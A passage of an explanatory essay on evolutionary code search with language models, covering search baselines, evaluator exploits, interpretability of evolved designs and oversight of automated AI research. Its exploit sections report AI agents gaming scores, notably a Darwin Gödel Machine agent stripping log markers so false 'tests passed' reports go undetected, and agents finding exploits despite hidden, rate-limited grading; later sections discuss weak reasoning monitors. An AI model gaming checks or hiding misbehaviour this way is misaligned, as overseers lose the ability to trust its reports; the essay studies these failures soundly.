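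Building on the best prompt so far helped for reasons beyond the number of failures the model saw. When Yang and Shi gave the model a summary of all the original prompt's failures, with correct answers, but made it start from the original each time, it averaged 79%. When it built on the best prompt while seeing only four failures, it averaged 95%. As the model fixes some errors, others become visible, and the revised prompt keeps the earlier fixes. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer brought no clear gain.

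These tasks suited iteration because Yang and Shi deliberately withheld rules, such as a particular company's refund policy, that a model could not know from training and could learn only from feedback. The feedback also contained correct answers, which carry much more information than a score. Still, the results show that a language model can correct its earlier trials, which Campbell's blind searcher cannot do.

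*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) studies programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 64 proposals per run, and the feedback consisted of scores. Results kept improving with evolution, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws.

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) looked for the simplest loop that would work. In each round, their method draws up to 512 edits of the best program so far and keeps the best result. With a small open-weight model, it reached 2.635983 on circle packing after 14 rounds, slightly above the best published result at the time. It clearly beat independent edits of the original program on that problem, but did no better than independent edits on a problem about sums and differences of sets of numbers.

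Beck and colleagues then added many features of more elaborate systems, including several parents, rules that favor diversity, separate populations and the output of each program. None of them significantly improved the results. Keeping the best result and starting from it was the useful part, as on the row of 100 switches.

They also tried producing variety blindly, by adding random noise to the language model's weights before it wrote a program. Searches with this noise did worse than ones that left the weights alone and used the ordinary randomness in how a model picks its next word. Ordinary sampling works better because its variations come from what the model has learned about plausible code.

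### Random configurations and random draws

Studies in this area use "random" for two very different baselines. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) used both. It analyzed 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The language models chose a ready-made vision model, the kind of network to put on top of it, and how to train that network. The search space had 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings.

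| How the trials were chosen | Best score after 50 trials |
|---|---|
| Random configurations from the whole search space | 0.965 |
| The language models' proposals, in their actual order | 0.985 |
| Random draws from the language models' proposals | 0.988 |

(The score is average precision, and 1 is perfect.)

The language models easily beat random configurations. But when Li shuffled the order of the models' experiments, the best score after 50 trials was slightly higher than in the order the models had chosen. Drawing at random can work well if an informed proposer has already selected the options, but it works badly when most of them are poor. Gemini wrote the "random" programs that rivaled ShinkaEvolve, so they drew on its knowledge. Random configurations and the random programs in AutoML-Zero contained no such knowledge.

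However, Li's numbers do not measure the language models' initial knowledge, because the shuffled pool includes proposals that the models made after receiving many results. Li also counted only experiments that finished after people had fixed the last of four serious bugs. By then the models had run more than 7,000 experiments, which gave them a head start over the random configurations.

Those earlier experiments had led the language models to V-JEPA 2, a vision model trained on video. The 100 best experiments all used it, while only about one in six random configurations includes it. The language models spent the first ten days on models trained on still images, though anyone who knew the field might have tried a video model first. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from the results of earlier experiments rather than from what they learned in training. The comparison also covered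 only one main task and 172 random configurations.

### Knowledge in the problem statement

People supply another part of the knowledge when they set up the problem. In the uncertainty inequality, one of the nine mathematical problems, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. In the standard version, the function combines four terms, and the search sets how much of each to use. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple baselines reached 0.3521.

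Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow eight terms, and rescaled the terms to avoid rounding errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now all found 0.3482. Changing the formulation therefore improved the result about 20 times as much as searching with the old formulation had. When Gideoni and colleagues capped the size of each circle in the circle packing problem, all three methods again found the same answer, which was worse than before.

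Hints in the prompt also matter. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. The system found its best known result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The same advice made both simple baselines worse, possibly because it was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make. When only one system in a comparison has the advice, it can be easy to mistake the prompt's contribution for the search's.

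The starting program can also misdirect a search. On the problem about sets of numbers, Beck and colleagues began with code that searched only integers below 250, although the best known sets contain much larger ones. Their search reached 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. It reached 99% after they removed that code and described the best known sets in the prompt, though they also changed the model and gave programs more time to run.

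Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, traced which parts of a prompt most affect the code a model writes, and found that example code and its accompanying instructions had the strongest influence. They then put established optimization algorithms into the prompt as examples and used one of the simplest possible searches, which keeps one program and tries one change at a time. This combination had the best average rank in five of six settings against six other methods, some of which used much more sophisticated searches.

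The search loop is the blindest part of an evolutionary coding system, because it would work the same way on a problem about DNA or about circles. The language model that writes the proposals is informed, mainly by its training. The problem statement contains its writers' knowledge and limits what any search can find. The loop contributes most when a good solution takes many successive improvements, or when the results contain facts that the model could not have known.

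### What stronger models could change

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable. A model that knows more will get more right before it receives any feedback, which leaves less for the loop to add. Yang and Shi repeated five of their tasks with Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku reached 64% accuracy when it always revised the original, compared with 51% for GPT-4.1 mini. Building on the best version instead added 34 points for Haiku and 44 for GPT-4.1 mini.

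A stronger model might also learn more from each result. It could work out why a design failed, run a smaller experiment to check, and drop a whole line of ideas at once. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models as proposers on eight tasks. Models that did well without feedback tended to do well in the search, but models that started at a similar level often finished with very different results. The best ones made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the search space. Very novel proposals did not predict success. Using results well therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from knowing a lot, and could improve independently.

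The largest change would come if models, rather than people, formulated the problem. In the work on the uncertainty inequality, people noticed that four terms were too few, and none of the systems could change that limit. A model that checked the formulation before searching could improve results more than any change to the search loop has so far.

An experiment to measure how much a model learns from its results would need a problem whose solution is not in the training data. The same model would work on it under three conditions, with the same prompt and number of tokens: independent draws, a loop that shows the model the true scores of earlier programs, and a loop that shuffles those scores among the programs before showing them. In both loops, the software would still use the true scores to choose parents. If the model did as well with shuffled scores as with true ones, it would not be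 using the scores it was shown, and any advantage over independent draws would come from selection and from having good code to edit.

In this experiment, the model could also rank its proposals before each test, which would give a direct estimate of Simonton's *v*. GLM-4.7 would probably do poorly, judging by its predictions in Smith's experiment. If a newer model's rankings were accurate from the start, its training would be guiding the search. If they became more accurate as the results came in, but not when the scores were shuffled, the model would be learning from its own experiments.

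## What happens when the score is wrong?

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well on its test, just as natural selection favors anything that leaves more descendants, including parasites that contribute nothing to their hosts. The search uses only the test's score, even when that score doesn't reflect the task the test's writer had in mind. If a flaw in the test lets a useless design score well, the search will keep that design and build on it.

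A high score can mislead in two ways. The design may have scored well by luck, in which case its score will probably fall when someone tests it again. Or it may be an *evaluator exploit*, a proposal that scores well through a flaw in the test rather than by doing the task. Retesting an exploit usually gives the same high score.

### The optimizer's curse

When many designs are given noisy scores, the highest score usually overstates how good its design is, as happened with the agent designs that Gideoni and colleagues tested. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

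Suppose each score is a design's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error follow bell curves with variances *Q* and *E*, then on average a share *Q*/(*Q* + *E*) of the top-scoring design's lead over the average design is real. If both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer among 1,000 designs will score about 4.6 points above average but will be only about 2.3 points better. Testing each design ten times and averaging the results cuts *E* to a tenth, which shrinks the top scorer's lead to about 3.4 points, of which 3.1 are real. The repeated tests give a more accurate score and also find a better design, but they require ten times as much testing.

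Luck of this kind can be mistaken for overfitting, in which a search adapts to quirks of the data used for scoring. Researchers had noticed that AI agents working on Kaggle competitions (public machine learning contests) improved for some hours and then got worse on the final test. They blamed overfitting, but in *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected noise in the scores. In the earlier systems, agents divided up the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a lucky division could make a poor program win.

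AIRA2 divides the data once. Agents train on 80% of it, a separate program scores them on another 10% whose answers they never see, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final program. With this split, the system beat an average of 71.8% of competition entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours, compared with 56.8% and 56.3% without it. Choosing the final program on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched data, so overfitting can't have been the main problem.

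Hambardzumyan and colleagues also saw a worse failure under the old arrangement. Sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score regardless of the data. No working program could beat that score, so the search stopped making progress.

### One transaction out of a hundred

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues came across an exploit while studying how to divide a budget between starting more searches and running each one for longer. They tested three evolutionary coding systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with GPT-5 mini writing the proposals. The five tasks were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem, scheduling work for servers that run language models, planning low-cost data transfers, and scheduling transactions. Each system made 40 separate runs of 200 rounds on each task, and the researchers used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any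 smaller number of runs and rounds.

The best system depended on the budget. On data transfers, EvoX came last if each system had one run and first if each had forty. The best way to divide a budget into runs also differed between systems. On the server task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, so they can easily rank the wrong system first.

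In the transaction task, a program has to order the 100 transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish quickly. Its score is 10^6/(1 + *T*), where *T* measures how long the schedules take. The evaluator checked that the transactions in a schedule formed a valid ordering, but not that all 100 were there. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99. This reduced *T* to 46 and raised the score to 21,277, about four times the best earlier result.

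| System | Expected score, one run | Best score, 40 runs | Transactions that the best program scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

The only system whose best program did the whole job finished last. AdaEvolve's lead in the one-run column is also misleading, because that column averages all 40 runs, including two that found the exploit. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

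A small search would probably have missed the flaw. If 5% of runs find an exploit, three runs have a 14% chance of including at least one, and 40 runs have an 87% chance. As a search grows, luck raises the best score only slowly, but the chance of finding an exploit approaches 100%. There is also no limit to how far an exploit can outscore every real solution.

Anyone would check a score four times the record. OpenEvolve's exploit is more worrying because its result looks like ordinary progress. Leaving out about 45 transactions in one workload put it just 13% ahead of EvoX.

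Repeating the test didn't help either. The evaluator draws its workloads at random, so Oved and colleagues retested each run's best program on new ones to average out the luck. The exploit survived because the new workloads went through the same incomplete check, as secret workloads would have.

### Tall creatures and empty lists

People who work with simulated evolution had been swapping stories like this for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them. In one from 1994, Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to walk and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

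GenProg, a program that repairs software by mutating its code, scored candidate repairs by how many tests they passed. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

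Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A few random changes can make a program return an empty list, while a correct repair may need several particular changes at once. A blind search will therefore probably find the loophole first.

### An agent that edits its own code

In the examples so far, the search itself did not change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the design being tested is also the program that writes the next design. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

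The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then tries ten tasks, and more if it does well. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, including mediocre ones. On one benchmark, two of the final agent's ancestors scored below their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

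After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the gains came from changes such as finer editing tools and making several attempts before choosing one. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, solving 28.9% of the tasks, twice as many as the original agent.

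The exploit appeared in a side experiment with a different goal. The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including reports that all tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues had the system evolve agents that did this less. Their check detected false reports using special markers that the agent's code added to its logs whenever a tool ran.

One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the logs, although it had been instructed not to change them. The false reports continued, but the check could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues found the exploit by reading the code. If they had relied on the scores alone, they would have picked the wrong agent.

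The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that exploits were more frequent when agents could see it. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the agents could still edit the logs the code relied on. Sakana AI, which took part in this work, has since said that part of the central engineering problem of self-improving AI is self-modifications that do well on benchmarks but fail in real use.

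### What the remedies catch

A validity check added after an exploit covers only the flaw that someone has found. One line of code would make the transaction evaluator count to 100, but it would leave any other flaws in place. When Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump, he first scored them by how high their center of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height of whichever block had started lowest, and the creatures evolved into long poles that toppled and swung their feet into the air.

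Even careful mathematical checks have gaps. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. A formal proof closes this gap because it covers every point. In one case, other AI systems proved an AlphaEvolve construction and converted the proof into a computer-checkable form. For harder constructions in the same family, the conversion failed and people checked the proofs by hand. But a proof guarantees only the statement that somebody wrote down. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that the mathematician still has to make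 sure the score reflects the intended mathematics.

Hidden tests protect against exploits that depend on knowing the test data, as long as the data stays hidden. Zhengyao Jiang of Weco AI described one search in which a loose programming interface leaked test data to the agent in 13 ways, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026). A stricter interface ended the exploits in that run.

Yet a score alone can leak the answers. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no answers, and the agent sees how many it got right after each submission. As with the row of 100 switches, an agent that changes one answer at a time will know them all after about 100 submissions, without learning anything about the task.

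Limiting submissions slows this down, but Anthropic found that it helped little in practice with its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The agents still found exploits after Anthropic removed the answers from their computers and scored their predictions remotely. Only a limit as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the exploits. Under any workable limit, the agents rationed their submissions and found the same exploits.

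Mutation and selection can produce designs that behave differently in a separate test, without any understanding of what a test is. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured it in an isolated environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the inputs of the test environment and stop reproducing there. When Ofria made the inputs match normal conditions, organisms evolved that reproduced faster only part of the time, at random, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction in the ordinary environment.

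### Fewer exploits, but not none

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI with hidden scores built into both levels of its search. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, guided by a score it can see. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on data that the research agent never sees.

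In eight days the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Across this run and two others, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that were graded had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so selecting on that score alone would have accepted them. But the outer loop selects on the hidden grade, so over time it could favor rewrites that exploit the grade's flaws. A rewrite could also be accepted because of noise, and all later rewrites would then build on it. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks. It beat the original on all four and matched or beat the engineers' agent.

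Srikanth and colleagues also measured exploits on a kind of task not used in the selection. Each agent wrote faster kernels for a chip and saw only how fast each one ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted an exploit if a kernel was over 2% faster by itself but then crashed in training or lost more than half of that gain. The exploit rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one from the middle of the run, 32% for the final one and 39% for the engineers' agent.

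With 38 cases per agent, those rates come to 21, 15, 12 and 15 exploits. The drop from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the gap between 12 and 15 could easily be chance. The definition of an exploit is also broad, since it includes a kernel that works less well in a larger program, whether or not it takes advantage of the test. A third of the final agent's results still failed to hold up.

It is unclear why the rate fell. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that the score will be based on hidden data, which may have helped. The agent also has a rule for avoiding lucky scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on finished runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

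Human review can catch what automatic checks miss. In one of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, an evolutionary search inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Its answers scored very well by a standard geological criterion, but an expert saw immediately that no real ground looks like that. Reviewers need to examine only the winners, which is far less work than checking thousands of proposals. But this expert could recognize a wrong answer on sight, whereas a score 13% above the previous one gives a reviewer little reason for suspicion.

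### Does it help to know the intent?

A language model can usually infer what a test is for. GPT-5 mini surely had enough information to work out that a scheduler should schedule everything, and in 38 of 40 AdaEvolve runs it didn't produce the one-transaction program. Random mutation has no such information to steer it away from an exploit. In AIDE², the final agent even included a patch for a flaw in one task's scoring script, which failed every test case if a single case crashed. The fix served the purpose of the test and presumably raised the agent's own score as well.

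In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment, the score and the intended goal diverged. The agent removed the markers that the check relied on, despite explicit instructions about them. Knowledge also widens the range of possible exploits. Random changes can find an exploit as simple as an empty list, but they would rarely produce a coherent rewrite of a logging system that happens to disable a check. Agents exploited the score more often when they could read the checking code, which suggests that better information about the evaluator makes the problem worse, even if better information about the task helps. *SpecBench* (2026), an earlier study from the Weco group, found that the gap between visible and hidden scores widens as coding tasks become longer and more complex, and these are the tasks where informed proposers are most useful.

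None of these studies tested random mutation and a language model on the same flawed evaluator, so they don't show which exploits it more. Even a low rate of exploits per proposal may be too high for a large search. AdaEvolve's 40 runs made 8,000 proposals and found the one-transaction exploit in two runs, or about once per 4,000 proposals. At that rate, the chance of finding it at least once is 2.5% in 100 proposals and 92% in 10,000. A proposer that wrote exploits one-tenth as often would reach the same 92% after 100,000 proposals, and the search would still pick the exploit as its best result.

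## Can people understand what the search finds, and keep up with it?

The researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine caught its exploit by reading the agent's code. That kind of check works only if people can make sense of what a search produces, which they might do at four levels:

- reading the design, so that they can say what each part does
- explaining why it works
- predicting where it will fail
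- reconstructing how the search found it

People can have some of these without the others. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years. Chemists can draw the molecule, and its history runs from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials. Doctors know from long experience which patients should avoid it. But scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

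### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip, as described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was a grid of small logic cells, and software could set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbors. Thompson used 100 cells, whose settings took 1,800 bits. The circuit had to produce one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. This was difficult because the circuit had no clock and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' cycles last about 100,000 times longer.

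The search began with 50 random settings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged, and the rest were recombined and mutated copies of the higher scorers. Earlier attempts, which scored circuits only on whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed. Averaging the voltage gave circuits credit for partly separating the tones, which the search needed to make progress. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

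He then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half had any path to the output. Next he held cells at constant values, keeping each change that did no harm, until 32 cells remained that he couldn't hold constant. Some of those had no path to the output either, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. He could read all 1,800 bits, but they described only part of the design, because the rest depended on the physics of the silicon.

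This also affected where the circuit failed. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

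Thompson and Paul Layzell later tried to explain the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They found that its output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each high part of the input wave, and that the result depends on how long the high part lasted. Yet they detected no activity in the circuit while the input was high. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behavior. In the evolutionary record, the first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same logic diagram as its predecessor, which didn't respond. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, but they couldn't confirm it.

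They had more success with the unconnected cells, which they found adjust the timing of sensitive signals passing next to them. They also established that each input cycle returns the whole circuit to the same state, so a fault is very unlikely to develop after long use. They could therefore largely rule out one important kind of failure without explaining the core of the mechanism.

Evolved code rarely causes this much trouble. Thompson points out that human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they would have to work out the physics of all the metal and silicon at once. Programming languages build in such restrictions, so a program's results normally depend on its instructions and not on the chip that runs it. A search loop can also save every version of a program. In the runs Pelleriti and colleagues studied, a person could trace the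 ancestry of a typical winning program on a mathematical task by reading about six edits.

People can't always read or explain what a search finds. DiscoRL's learned rule is a list of 754,778 numbers. Nobody outside Google can read the "counterintuitive" chip circuit that AlphaEvolve found, because Google hasn't published it. AutoML-Zero's programs were short and public, but its makers couldn't explain why so many of them calculated the learning rate in the same odd way.

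### Catching up with AI-found algorithms

In October and November 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems about algorithms. These results are a good test of how quickly people can explain something they didn't help design.

People have often struggled with one another's proofs, too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls reading an early manuscript by Johan Håstad as a graduate student in 1985. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He also gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his field. Irit Dinur later found a much simpler proof of that theorem.

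By that standard, people caught up with the most prominent AI results very quickly. One was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows like *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of *n*.

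Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had both posted somewhat slower versions of the algorithm with easier proofs. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's. He also says the algorithm brings nothing new for some problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, which takes too many variables to translate into 3-SAT. Within four weeks, a blogger with a physics doctorate had written an outline for general readers, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026).

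AI also produced a faster algorithm for 3SUM, which asks whether any three of *n* given integers add up to zero. Experts had widely believed that nobody could lower the exponent in the *n*² running time. Researchers had already worked out what else would follow from such an algorithm. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, writes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that they knew of some 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, meaning that a faster algorithm for one speeds up all of them.

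The third case is matrix multiplication. In August 2026 the best known method took about *n*^2.371 steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and in October OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The original result held only for complex numbers, but a later paper extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be optimal, but he writes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

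Simplifying a proof or extending it to new cases is good evidence that somebody can explain it, since both require knowing which parts matter. It isn't clear how much of the simplifying and extending people did without AI. The results were also among the best known in the field, so they had the attention of its best researchers.

Most AI-written mathematics gets far less attention. One night in early October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 372 open problems, and Fortnow expects researchers to need a while to process them. If checking a paper takes two weeks, one expert would need about 27 years to check 700. Thirty experts could do it in a year, but the releases have continued. When the 3-SAT result came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on his blog that it had arrived "even as we struggle to digest the previous courses".

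The people who publish a proof may not understand it either. Anthropic also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and the repository Hexagon labels its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), "Human understanding: some parts". An internal model found the core algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Reading all of that would take 700 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. A reader can learn the algorithm from the paper much faster, but reconstructing how the model found it would take months.

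Many mathematicians object to this. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 survey replies, defends the norm that authors should understand and verify their own arguments. It notes that AI can now give people arguments they can neither understand nor check. *ProofForum* (2026) describes a website that Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, has set up for people to examine and correct AI-generated proofs.

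Mathematics is a favorable case for understanding what a search finds. A proof contains the reason its result is true, and software can check it even before anyone understands it. A new AI training method usually comes with only test scores. Nobody can prove that it will still work in a model a hundred times larger, so people who can't explain why it works have to try it at that size.

### More than anyone can read

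Even designs that people could understand may go unread if AI researchers produce too much text. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Simon Lermen (2026) considers a company running 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about 10^12 tokens a day in total. He estimates that a thousand people reading 40 hours a week would get through about 10^8 words a day, so they would need summaries about 10,000 times shorter than the original, equivalent to reducing a 100,000-word book to ten words. Lermen expects the ratio to reach a million by 2030 if the number of AI researchers grows along with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling about every seven months.

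The estimate probably exaggerates what people need to read, because it counts every token of reasoning. Research directors don't follow every thought their staff have. If each AI researcher filed one 500-word report a day, 10,000 of them would write 5 million words a day, which would take up about 6% of the human readers' time. At Lermen's growth rate, it would take about two and a half years for the reports alone to exceed what those people could read. Until then, the main difficulty would be knowing whether the reports were accurate, since AI systems would be writing them.

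Lermen has doubts about that too. People who supervise a reliable automated process tend to stop checking after the first few rounds go well, and false alarms make them even less careful. One proposed safeguard is a monitor, a second AI system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. But models don't always write down the reasoning they actually use, and some researchers are developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. An automated researcher told to make models more efficient might adopt such a method because it scores well, which would remove the text its supervisors rely on.

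Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had similar worries. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that researchers already found it hard to understand AI outputs fully. They expect heavily automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to leave less time for reviewing them, partly because companies are racing one another. One participant from a leading AI company had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. The workshop's findings are expert judgments rather than measurements, and participants disagreed widely about how fast automation would go.

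Carter thinks the chief danger is that useful discoveries will be lost in a mass of AI output that no institution can work through. He also expects AI scientists to develop concepts that don't correspond to human ones, and compares them to chess engines, whose best moves even grandmasters can't always explain. He concludes that people won't be able to use discoveries they can't interpret. But his own example of metformin suggests they can. Trials had shown when the drug was safe, so doctors could prescribe it without knowing how it worked.

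### Measuring how far oversight has fallen behind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organization GovAI, proposes 14 measures, including ways for companies to check whether they are keeping up with automated research. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

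| Measure | What a company would record |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming of oversight | How many deliberate sabotage attempts its usual checks catch |
| Retrospectives | How much AI-written code and analysis has defects, at each level of review |
| Time allocation | How long researchers spend on each activity, including checking AI work |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributes to choices such as which large training runs to start |
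| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage real research or hide misbehavior |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval |

Permission lists, time tracking and surveys about important decisions are the easiest to start with. Retrospectives take the most work because somebody has to tag AI-written output and trace its defects later, but they come closest to measuring the gap itself. Red-teaming tests whether a company would catch an AI system instructed to cause trouble, but it doesn't measure how often a system would do so on its own.

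Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If AI systems have a growing role in important decisions while defects in their work become more common, the company should worry, even if neither trend looks alarming by itself.

None of the 14 measures directly tests whether people can explain a result, although understanding is half of the definition of oversight. A company could run a fairly simple test by asking the engineers responsible for a design found by search to predict how much performance would fall if a component were removed, then removing it and comparing their predictions with the result. If the predictions became less accurate from year to year, the engineers' understanding of the designs would be getting worse, even if the defect rate stayed the same.

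### Logs, explainers and simpler code

There are good reasons to think people can keep track of automated research. It leaves better records than human research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce detailed logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor the systems constantly, which human employees would not tolerate. People can also rerun an AI experiment with one part removed, as Real and colleagues did to explain AutoML-Zero's best program.

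However, a complete log of what a system did may not contain the true reason a design works. In AlphaEvolve, each edit comes with a short explanation, but the evaluator scores only the program. An edit with a mistaken explanation survives if its code scores well, and later proposals may build on both the code and the explanation.

AI systems can also help explain results. Fortnow suggests that readers who get stuck in a proof ask one for help. He finds that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them, so a good explainer doesn't have to be the system that made the discovery. Readers can also check whether an explanation of a proof is right. It is riskier to trust an AI system's account of why a training method works, or to rely on a monitor to catch bad research. Lermen thinks it is unclear whether anyone can build a reliable monitor,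 because he expects automation to speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on making AI trustworthy. He also cites evidence that larger and more capable models give less faithful accounts of their own reasoning.

A third reply is that people can steer searches toward simple designs by limiting a program's length or subtracting points for extra code. How much performance or efficiency this sacrifices depends on which designs it rules out. Thompson argued that his circuit used much less silicon than a conventional design would need because he hadn't required it to have separate parts or a clock. In software, simplifying has often sacrificed little. Lion, for example, worked just as well after people removed its redundant code. Models that reason in numbers instead of words may be a harder case, if they turn out to be much more efficient.

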